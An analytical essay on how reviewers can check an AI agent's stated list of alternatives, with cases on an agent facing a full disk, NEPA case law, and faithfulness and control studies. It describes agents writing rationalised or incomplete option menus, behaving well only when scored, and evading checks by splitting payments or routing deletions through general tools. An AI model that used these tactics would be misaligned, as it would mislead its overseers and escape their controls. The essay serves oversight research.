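If a company makes its agent compare alternatives before every action, the agent's log will contain an option menu, the list of alternatives the agent says it considered. An agent dealing with a full disk might list deleting old backups, compressing the logs and asking the administrator, and give its reasons for rejecting two of them.

A reviewer will be tempted to treat the alternatives an agent lists in its stated reasoning as its full option set, because the list is short and already written down, while nobody can list every option the agent really had in an open-ended setting. If the list has four entries, the reviewer needs only three comparisons to decide whether the agent picked the least harmful one.

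The menu also contains information that a log of commands lacks. If compression is on it, the agent can't claim that it didn't know about compression. If the log records when the agent wrote each line, the reviewer can see whether the menu came before or after the first deletion. The reviewer can also often test the agent's reasons for dropping an option. For example, if the agent rejected compression because the server had no compression program, the reviewer can check this by running one command on a copy of the server.

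The alternatives listed in an agent's stated reasoning are at best some of the options it had, so a reviewer can use the list to prove that the agent breached a comparative norm, but not that it complied. If reviewers accepted the list as proof of compliance, an agent could pass every review by listing only the action it took.

### Four ways a menu can mislead

In the disk case, the expected harm was $2,000 for deleting the backups, $300 for asking and waiting, and $20 for compressing the logs. Suppose the agent deletes the backups and gives one of these menus, with its own estimates of harm.

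| Failure | Menu |
|---|---|
| An omitted option | Delete old backups ($2,000); rent a second server ($2,600) |
| A weak option included to lose | Delete old backups ($2,000); wipe the server and reinstall everything ($60,000) |
| A decoy | Delete old backups; ask and wait; delete recent backups |
| A menu written after the choice | Delete old backups ($2,000); ask and wait ($2,500); compress logs ($3,000) |

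The list that includes the rented server leaves out both of the better options. The agent may have hidden them or not thought of them, and the reviewer can't tell from the list which happened. Either way, deletion can be a hundred times as harmful as compression even if every estimate on the list is correct.

Nobody would choose to wipe the server. An agent might list that option because a rule requires at least one alternative, or because a longer list makes its reasoning look more careful. The reviewer should count the serious alternatives to the chosen action, and this list has none.

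A decoy affects how the reviewer compares the other options. Deleting old backups lets the nightly job start at once but puts $2,000 at risk, while asking delays the job until morning but puts no backups at risk. Suppose the list also includes a decoy, deleting recent backups, which would delay the job by an hour and put $5,000 at risk. Deleting old backups is better than the decoy on both delay and risk, while asking is better only on risk. Experiments on consumer choice have found that people tend to move towards an option that clearly beats a decoy, even though the decoy adds no information about the other two options. A reviewer who has a single figure for the harm of each option is better protected against this effect, because $2,000 is more than $300 whatever other options are listed.

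The last menu in the table lists all three options, but the agent has inflated the harm from two of them. This is a rationalised menu, written to make an earlier choice look best. Writing a menu after acting doesn't itself breach a best-option norm, since an agent that compressed the logs out of habit and then wrote a menu would still have complied. But such a menu is weak evidence, because the agent could choose the entries and estimates to fit what it had done.

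### Environmental impact statements

US government agencies have had to write lists of alternatives for more than fifty years. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency that wants to build, fund or approve a major project must first prepare an environmental impact statement. The statement describes the project's significant environmental effects and the feasible alternatives to it. The agency often favours the project, and it also decides which alternatives to discuss.

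An agency can limit the alternatives to a project through the purpose it states, because only options that achieve that purpose count as alternatives. A federal appeals court warned in *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997) that an agency could evade NEPA by contriving "a purpose so slender" that no competing alternatives remained. The Corps had approved a reservoir in southern Illinois to supply a city and a nearby water district from a single source. That purpose ruled out supplying them separately, an option the court held the Corps should have considered.

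Other courts accepted shorter lists of alternatives. In 1990 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Toledo's plan to turn its airport into a cargo hub for an air carrier. The FAA's environmental impact statement compared only two options in detail, approving the expansion and doing nothing. In 1991 an appeals court found that the FAA had complied with NEPA, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991). The decision appeared to narrow the range of alternatives an agency must consider when it issues a permit. Kirsch and Rippy (1991), in *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington*, proposed a reading that would reconcile the decision with the federal regulations of the time.

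The current rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had prepared a statement of more than 3,600 pages before approving an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the statement included too little about the extra oil drilling and refining that might follow. The justices reversed 8–0, three of them for separate reasons (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025).

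The dispute was about the railway's effects, so the court didn't have to decide when a list of alternatives is too narrow, but its reasoning covers alternatives too. Courts must be at their "most deferential" when reviewing an agency's judgements about which alternatives exist and whether they are feasible. They should not interfere as long as the agency's choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. Even if the statement is deficient, a court need not cancel the project unless there is reason to think that a fuller statement might have changed the agency's decision. A challenger can still argue that an agency defined its purpose too narrowly, but will probably find it harder to win.

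The Supreme Court gave two main reasons for deference, and neither applies fully to AI agents. One is that NEPA governs only procedure. An agency has to report the alternatives but may then choose a more harmful one, so a poor menu doesn't by itself make the decision unlawful. Under a best-option norm, an omitted option that was less harmful does make the action a breach, whether or not the agent would have changed its mind. The other reason is that strict review had delayed projects and led agencies to write ever longer statements. A company can rerun a coding agent on a copy of the server in minutes, so delay matters less. The concern about length does carry over. If reviewers penalise short menus, agents will learn to write long ones, and length is easy to supply with options like wiping the server. (Congress responded to the growth of impact statements in 2023 by generally limiting them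 to 150 pages.)

### Whether stated reasons explain a model's answer

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An agent's list of alternatives is usually part of this text. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Several experiments show that it sometimes doesn't, though they studied reasoning in general rather than lists of alternatives.

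Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models the same question in both directions. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no 198 times out of 200, and in one of these answers it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the correct answer was yes, but the model answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of those answers, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

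The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions about topics such as locations and release dates, collecting ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points higher on one question than on the other and its mistakes followed a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
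|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Often, a model changed its facts to suit its answer, for instance by giving the same film different release dates. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models tended to lean towards an answer and then construct reasons for it. They found signs of this leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began. But they acknowledge that the facts may have changed because rewording a question affects which ones a model recalls.

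The low rates at the bottom of the table are encouraging, but those models may still rationalise often, because the method detects rationalisation only when it produces contradictory answers. An agent that always deletes backups and always writes a plausible list of alternatives would never contradict itself. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may do better or worse.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs inside models that they had settled on an answer before reasoning. They used five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four kinds of question, each with two possible answers. For each model and kind of question, they built a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity just before it started to reason.

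They measured the probes by AUC. If we take one question the model goes on to answer yes and one it goes on to answer no, the AUC is the chance that the probe scores the first higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 |
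| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The probes did worst on the logic questions, where writing out the reasoning generally improved accuracy most. On the other questions, the probes could often predict the answer before the model had written any reasoning. Cox and colleagues then shifted the model's internal activity in the direction the probe had found, which often reversed the answer. Sometimes a model also invented facts that fitted its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

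If larger agents work the same way, a reviewer can't conclude that the agent weighed its alternatives before deciding just because a list of them appears in the log before the deletion. The agent may have settled on deletion before it wrote the first entry. This seems more likely for routine decisions, which an agent can make without reasoning, than for hard ones.

Written reasoning can still influence a model's answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning changed their answers in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-following models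 and 24% for models trained to reason through reinforcement learning.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added hints to the questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Some models followed the hint without mentioning it, yet their confidence in the hinted answer grew as they reasoned. Their reasoning influenced the answer but left out an important cause of it. An agent could likewise use its list of alternatives to decide without stating the real reason the list left out compression, which might be a remark in its instructions that the job was urgent.

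### Choosing from a supplied list

Two studies from October 2026 show how much a list of options can affect a model's choice. In both, someone else supplied the list, so neither study shows how honestly an agent describes its own alternatives.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. In most of the tests, Jev classified customer messages by topic. The researchers first offered only the correct label and the most tempting wrong one, then added a third. If Jev scored each label on its own merits, an irrelevant third label would take a little probability from both without changing their relative odds. A correct label that was twice as likely as the wrong one would stay twice as likely.

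The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. Every kind of added label changed the odds by more than chance could explain. On the two main datasets, the change typically multiplied or divided the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. Even adding a news topic unrelated to the message changed the odds, though the topic itself received at most 0.1% of the probability. On the banking messages, adding one label changed Jev's first choice in 5–6% of cases, or 15% if the new label was a paraphrase of the wrong one.

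The results were less favourable to the idea of a decoy. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and slightly improved the odds of the correct one, whereas a decoy effect would have made the wrong answer more attractive. Adding a near-copy of an option therefore seems to hurt that option for this model. However, the added labels were only similar to the wrong answer, and a true decoy has to be plainly worse, as deleting recent backups is worse than deleting old ones. People who review menus may also react differently from Jev.

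Jev's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4% when the researchers lengthened the list by adding 253 labels, mostly from unrelated subjects. A reviewer who uses a model like this to judge menus could instead ask a separate yes-or-no question about each entry. Rajput and colleagues found that this made each entry's score almost independent of the others, but the model picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often.

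*Learning to Formalize* (Pei, Wang et al., 2026) separated forming the list of alternatives from choosing among them. Its main example is a simulated robot arm that must carry out spoken-style instructions. In one version, Jev chose each movement from up to 34 generic motions. In the other, a language model proposed three target positions for the arm based on the situation, and Jev chose among them. The robot completed 22 of 200 tasks (11%) with the generic motions and 93 (46.5%) with the proposed positions.

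The same selector did more than four times as well with a list less than a tenth as long. The lists also differed in the kind of action they offered, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of omissions. But the logic of the design doesn't depend on those figures. As Pei and colleagues write, "the selector cannot repair an omitted alternative". A reviewer who checks only whether the agent chose well from its list can't correct for omissions either.

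### Testing for a rationalised menu

A reviewer with a saved copy of the agent and the server can change the options and see how the agent responds. Suppose the agent deleted the backups and wrote the list of options in which asking costs $2,500 and compressing costs $3,000.

One test is to add a clearly better option. The reviewer attaches an empty 200 GB disk to the copy of the server, adds a note that the job may use it, and runs the agent 20 times. If the agent chooses by comparing its options, it should use the disk in nearly every run. If it deletes the backups in 15 of the 20 runs and finds a new objection to the disk each time, the comparison probably isn't determining its choice. Since even irrelevant additions can change a model's choice, the reviewer should also do 20 runs with a useless extra option, such as a full disk.

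This test can expose reasons that have no effect, but an agent can pass it and still write incomplete lists of alternatives, because using a better option that a note points out is easier than looking for one.

The reviewer can also remove the runner-up, which here is asking the administrator, by changing the instructions to say that the administrator can't be reached. Nothing else has changed, so the agent should still prefer deletion, and its estimate for compression should stay near $3,000. If it now compresses the logs, the losing option was affecting its choice, as a decoy would. If it still deletes the backups but now puts compression at $8,000, it may be adjusting the estimates to keep deletion comfortably ahead. Because models vary from run to run, the reviewer again needs many runs of each version.

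A reviewer can also test the agent's ranking by removing its top choice. If the reviewer makes the backups impossible to delete, the agent should ask the administrator, the option it ranked second. If it compresses the logs in most runs instead, the list did not reflect its preferences.

For the last test, the reviewer gives another model, or a fresh copy of the agent, a description of the server before the deletion and asks for options without revealing what the agent chose. The reviewer then compares this list with the agent's menu, and can check on the copy of the server whether any option the menu omitted would have been less harmful than what the agent did. If one would have been, the agent breached the norm, whatever the reason for the omission.

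A reviewer needs several cases to tell whether the agent fits its lists of alternatives to its choices. Suppose that 80% of independent lists mention compression. If the agent leaves it out once, that is weak evidence, because it would happen by chance one time in five. But if the agent leaves it out all five times it deletes backups, and the cases are independent, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. The suspicion would be stronger still if the agent listed compression whenever it chose to compress.

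An agent might also leave out compression every time because of a blind spot, so the reviewer should compare its list of alternatives with lists it writes before it has a task. If those earlier lists include compression, the agent knew of it. An agent that recognises a test may also behave better than usual, which is the reverse of sandbagging but creates the same difficulty for a reviewer.

### Making menus more informative

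Developers may be able to train models to report their reasons more accurately. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a second model predict what the first would do in a changed situation. For example, they add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" to a question. The second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts how it would have answered without the hint. If the hint changed the answer, the reasoning has to show this for the prediction to be correct. If the hint made no difference, reasoning that claimed it did would mislead the second model, so the training discourages that too.

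On hints of this kind, the training raised the second model's score for detecting their influence by 35 points. The gain was only about 2 points when the changed situation was a more general variation on the question, such as asking which thing is least likely instead of most likely. The improvement also did not carry over to hints *against* an answer.

The same method could in principle apply to menus. A developer could show an agent's menu to a second model and reward the agent when that model correctly predicts what the agent would do if asking became impossible or an empty disk appeared. But the failure with hints against an answer suggests the method may work poorly here, since an agent's menu consists mostly of reasons against the options it rejected. The method also rewards only honesty about the choice, so an agent could admit that it deletes backups because deletion is quick and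 still go on deleting them.

A fixed format can make an agent's list of options easier to examine. Jansen (2026), in *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, trained models to state a question, list the options and criteria, weight each criterion, and score every option on every criterion. The option with the highest weighted total wins. In the disk case, an agent might use two criteria and score the options out of 10.

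| Option | Speed | Safety | Total if speed has a weight of 0.5 | Total if speed has a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Compress logs | 8 | 10 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Ask and wait | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

With equal weights, compression wins easily. An agent that had already settled on deletion could make deletion win by giving speed a weight of 0.8. But the format lets the reviewer see the 0.8 and ask why speed mattered four times as much as safety. In an ordinary paragraph of reasoning, the agent might only say that time was short.

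Jansen measured whether the models did the arithmetic correctly. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, got every calculation right on 95 of 100 test questions, and the smallest, with 0.8 billion, on 2. Another AI system compared each model's answers from before and after training, and preferred the trained version 61 times out of 100 for the largest model and 98 times for the smallest. So the format seems to improve answers, at least on these invented decisions. But both columns of totals in the disk example are arithmetically correct, so checking the calculations would not distinguish the rationalised menu from the honest one. The experiment also did not test whether the models had listed all the good options or whether the scores reflected how they decided.

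Companies can deal with lists of options written after the choice by having one model write the list and another choose. In a second experiment, Pei and colleagues trained a small model on 36,453 lists of options written by a larger one. The small model then wrote three options for each decision, and a separate model they had not retrained chose among them. On 1,011 simulated robot tasks, this setup succeeded 52.6% of the time, compared with 11.8% when the small model had no such training. A 27-billion-parameter model that produced its actions directly succeeded 31.8% of the time. The experiment gave the models exact information about the state of the simulation, which a real robot or coding agent might lack.

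A model that writes the list before anyone has chosen can't tailor it to the choice, and the log will show which options the chooser received. But the model can still repeat the patterns of the model it learned from. Pei and colleagues note that their training has no separate reward for covering the useful options, and that near-duplicates may be easier for a model to reproduce. For the full disk, the model might offer three sets of backups to delete, and the chooser would pick the least harmful without considering compression.

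## Rewriting norms so that compliance can be checked

Better lists of alternatives help a reviewer catch breaches, but they can't show that an agent with a computer and internet access chose the best option. A company could replace "take the least harmful effective option" with a norm that a reviewer can confirm the agent followed. The table applies five such norms to the full-disk example. The amounts in the rules are illustrative, and, as before, renting a second server costs $2,600.

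| Replacement | Rule for the full disk | Delete backups ($2,000) | Ask and wait ($300) | Compress logs ($20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | At most $50 worse than the best known option | Breach | Breach | Complies |
| Fixed list | No worse than the best of deleting, asking and renting | Breach | Complies | Complies |
| Fixed default | No worse than asking | Breach | Complies | Complies |
| Absolute threshold | At most $500 of expected harm | Breach | Complies | Complies |
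| Prohibition | Never delete backups | Breach | Complies | Complies |

All five norms rule out deletion. Four allow asking, although asking is 15 times as harmful as compression. The tolerance norm rules out asking only if somebody has thought of compression.

### Close to the best known option

Under the tolerance norm, the reviewer needs to estimate the harm from the agent's action and from the best option anyone has identified. Compression complies whatever other options exist, because even a harmless option would be only $20 better. For an action with an expected harm of $300, the reviewer again has to search for alternatives.

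The norm doesn't catch any shortfall of up to $50. An agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a month could do $50,000 of avoidable harm in that month without a breach, and a developer could split one task into ten to get ten tolerances. A percentage tolerance would remove the benefit of splitting, but it would allow no shortfall when the best known option is harmless. The agent also has a reason to keep good options out of its log, because an option that nobody knows about can't count against it.

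### The best of a fixed list

If the company writes the list before the agent starts work, the agent can't tailor the list to its choice. The checker needs to know how harmful each listed option was and whether it was available that night.

The compliance check doesn't cover options missing from the list. The list in the table omits compression, so an agent that always asks would comply even if it knew how to compress the logs. The developer may prefer a list without the most careful options, because those take time and money. The agent can also make listed options unavailable. If it doesn't look at the disk until five minutes before the nightly job, it is too late to ask the administrator, and deletion becomes the best option left on the list.

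### No worse than a fixed default

A fixed default reduces the list of alternatives to one entry. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses such a default to price AI agents' side effects, such as payments, emails and database changes. Before each action, a program charges the agent a toll based on how much riskier the action is than the safe default.

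Chen defines the safe default as the available action that commits the agent to the least in the outside world while preserving the same intent. For example, the agent saves an email as a draft instead of sending it, drafts an invoice payment for approval instead of making it, and logs a proposal to delete a database table instead of deleting it.

The contract fixes these defaults beforehand, so the operator (the company running the agent) can't pick a favorable comparison after seeing the toll. Suppose the coding agent wants to delete old backups. If the operator could choose the default, it could claim that the agent would otherwise have deleted recent backups, which puts $5,000 at risk. Deleting the old ones would then look like an improvement.

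The toll for an action *a* with the default *a*₀ is

*c*(*a*) = *ρ*(loss from *a*) − *ρ*(loss from *a*₀)

where *ρ* turns an uncertain loss into a single figure. If the toll is negative, the agent pays nothing. In the disk case, the default is to log a proposed deletion and wait for the administrator, which costs $300. If *ρ* is the expected loss, the toll for deleting the backups is $2,000 − $300 = $1,700. Compared with the same default, compression has a toll of −$280, so it is free.

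Chen's preferred *ρ* gives extra weight to large losses:

*ρ*(*L*) = (1/*γ*) ln E[*e*<sup>*γL*</sup>]

The larger *γ* is, the greater the extra weight. If *γ* is 1/20,000, a 5% chance of losing $40,000 counts as 20,000 × ln(0.95 + 0.05*e*²), or about $5,544. The toll for deletion is then $5,244.

The agent has a budget for tolls and may take an action only if a cautious estimate of its toll fits within what is left. With a budget of $6,000, it could delete backups like these once but not twice. With a budget of zero, it could take only actions that seem no riskier than the default, which is the norm in the table.

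The checker needs to know only two losses, but one of them would have come from an action nobody took. Chen suggests estimating them with a simulator, a causal model or past logs. The comparison can't reveal options better than the default, so an agent that always asks is never penalized.

The least committing action can also be a harmful one. If the nightly job pays the staff and missing it would cost $10,000, waiting is riskier than deleting the backups. Deletion would then incur no toll, even though the agent could have compressed the logs for $20. Chen also warns that an agent may refuse to act if it has no less risky substitute, and doesn't claim that tolls improve outcomes overall.

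In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), Chen tested the system on three language models working with a real database. In one of two tasks, the model had to retire a table that looked unused but wasn't. With a budget of 500 units, the system prevented all losses in 30 runs across both tasks. This was almost guaranteed, because deleting the table required about 6,400 units. With a budget of 6,500, two models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and the third did in two of five. The default made the price comparable between models, but whether they could delete the table depended on the size of the budget.

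In separate stress tests of the system's rules, Chen showed how to exploit a fixed default. A $500 refund required 675 units, which was over budget, but ten $50 coupons required none because the rules treated small payments as safe. Chen closed this gap by adding up related payments and requiring 1.5 units for each dollar of the total above $50. The ten coupons then required 1.5 × 450 = 675 units, the same as the refund.

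An operator could also benefit from an agent that doesn't work. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers commands that fail because the agent wrote them in an invalid format. If the contract treats each failure as a safe default, the operator pays no toll for it. In one calculation, the average toll is about $7,132 and a successful action is worth $1,350, so an agent that always succeeds costs the operator a net $5,782 or so per action. An agent that always fails costs only $500 per action. A fee of about $5,282 for each failure would remove this advantage.

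### Good enough

With an absolute threshold, the checker only needs to know how harmful the agent's own action was. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often choose with such a threshold, looking for a satisfactory option instead of the best one. This became known as satisficing. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer above that.

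A rational seller who would rather have $25,000 than $16,000 may still have reason to use a threshold. One reason Simon gave is that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or reject each one before seeing the next. A threshold can also shorten the search. Simon estimated that the next 16 moves in the middle of a chess game could go about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for clearly winning positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

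In the disk case, the norm doesn't count any harm below $500. If the disk fills up on 200 nights, an agent that always asks will comply every time but cost the company $56,000 more than one that always compresses the logs. An agent could also comply while deleting the backups in five batches, each with an expected harm of $400. Or it could put the chance that the company will need them at 1% instead of 5%, which would reduce the estimated harm of deleting them all to $400.

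A lower limit would catch more. According to *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021), satisficing is equivalent to optimising when the threshold lies between the best option and the second best. With the three options in the disk case, any limit from $20 to just under $300 would allow only compression. But the company would have to know the options to choose such a limit, and it wanted a threshold because it couldn't list them.

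A limit can also be impossible to meet. If every option that night would cost at least $700, the agent would exceed the $500 limit whatever it did. Simon acknowledges that looking for a satisfactory option doesn't guarantee that one exists.

People sometimes want only an outcome that is good enough. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for a target range instead of a maximum, partly because many AI safety researchers see the unintended consequences of maximising as a major risk. For such an agent, a threshold is a reasonable goal as well as a convenient test of compliance.

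### Making the worst options unavailable

A prohibition also avoids comparisons, and a company can sometimes enforce it by making the forbidden action impossible. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that for the most serious violations this is better than training an agent not to commit them.

Their argument starts from the fact that developers train agents by scoring their behaviour. Suppose one agent never deletes backups without permission, while another refrains only when it thinks someone is scoring it. If the second agent recognises every scored run, the two behave identically in those runs and get the same scores, so developers can't use the scores to tell them apart. A disguised test could catch an agent that failed to recognise it, but the test would still be a scored run, so it would give no direct evidence about unscored ones. Baum and colleagues claim only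 that training results can't rule out the second kind of agent, not that training usually produces it.

They conclude that the worst options should be "not merely improbable but unavailable". A separate program should block them whether or not the agent cooperates. Its core should be fixed rules that people can verify, because an agent could learn to get round another trained model. In the disk case, the company could deny the agent permission to delete anything in the backup folder. A reviewer could then check the permissions once instead of checking every action, and it would no longer matter whether the agent thought anyone was watching.

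Making an option unavailable can be hard, because the checker has to cover every route to the forbidden result. In one of Chen's tests, a command to delete a database table passed through a general-purpose tool. The system treated it as an ordinary external action, required 230 units instead of 1,000, and let it through on a budget of 500. Chen fixed this by making the system read the commands inside such requests, but the fix covers only the patterns in the test. The coding agent might also overwrite the backups with a program of its own or ask another agent to delete them. The company could avoid listing these routes by allowing only a few approved commands, but the agent would then be much less useful.

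Checking compliance with the prohibition misses any harm it doesn't mention. An agent that compressed the logs and forgot to restart logging would leave the backups alone but cause an expected harm of $3,000, more than deleting them would. Developers also have a reason to keep the list of prohibitions short. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring and containment make agents perform worse, and expect companies under competitive pressure to cut them first. They therefore want governance to require these controls rather than rely on companies' goodwill.

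The main objection is that whoever writes a fixed list can't foresee the situations in which comparison matters most. Suppose the full disk will corrupt the customer database within minutes, at a cost of $100,000. Compression would take too long, and the administrator isn't answering. Deleting the old backups, with an expected harm of $2,000, is now by far the best option, but the company has made it impossible.

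Baum and colleagues concede that some norms, such as those against certain forms of manipulation or misleading framing, require case-by-case interpretation and can't be reduced to a list. They would leave these to human oversight and perhaps to the agent's trained dispositions. This concession doesn't cover the emergency, because "Never delete backups" needs little interpretation. It is usually a good rule, but following it in this emergency would be a mistake. The company could let an on-call engineer lift the block, but the engineer would then have to compare the options in a few minutes. Prohibitions work better for actions that would be wrong in almost any circumstances, such as disabling the agent's own monitoring.

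### Whether the easier norm is worth it

An easier norm saves the company the cost of searching for better options but leaves some avoidable harm undetected. If a thorough search costs $400 a night, the company saves money by not searching when the undetected harm comes to $280 a night, but loses money when it comes to $2,000.

The company can estimate the hidden harm by searching for better options on a sample of nights. If the disk fills up on 200 nights, searching on a random 20 would cost $8,000. If the agent's choices on those 20 nights were on average $280 worse than the best option found, the hidden harm would be about $56,000 over all 200 nights. The true figure could be higher, because the search may have missed better options. The company could then add compression to its list or make it the default. But a small sample will probably miss a rare emergency, which could cost more than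 all the ordinary nights combined.

The company could keep part of the comparative norm by requiring proof that the agent met the $500 limit and still letting a challenger show that a less harmful option was available. An agent that asked and waited would pass the first check but could fail the second if a challenger proposed compression. AI developers already mix thresholds and best-option norms in their published documents, though they don't always say which ones they expect anyone to verify.

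The mixture matters most in training. If a developer rewards an agent only for keeping expected harm under $500, an action with an expected harm of $499 gets the same reward as one with an expected harm of $20. The agent may learn to comply perfectly without learning to look for the less harmful option.
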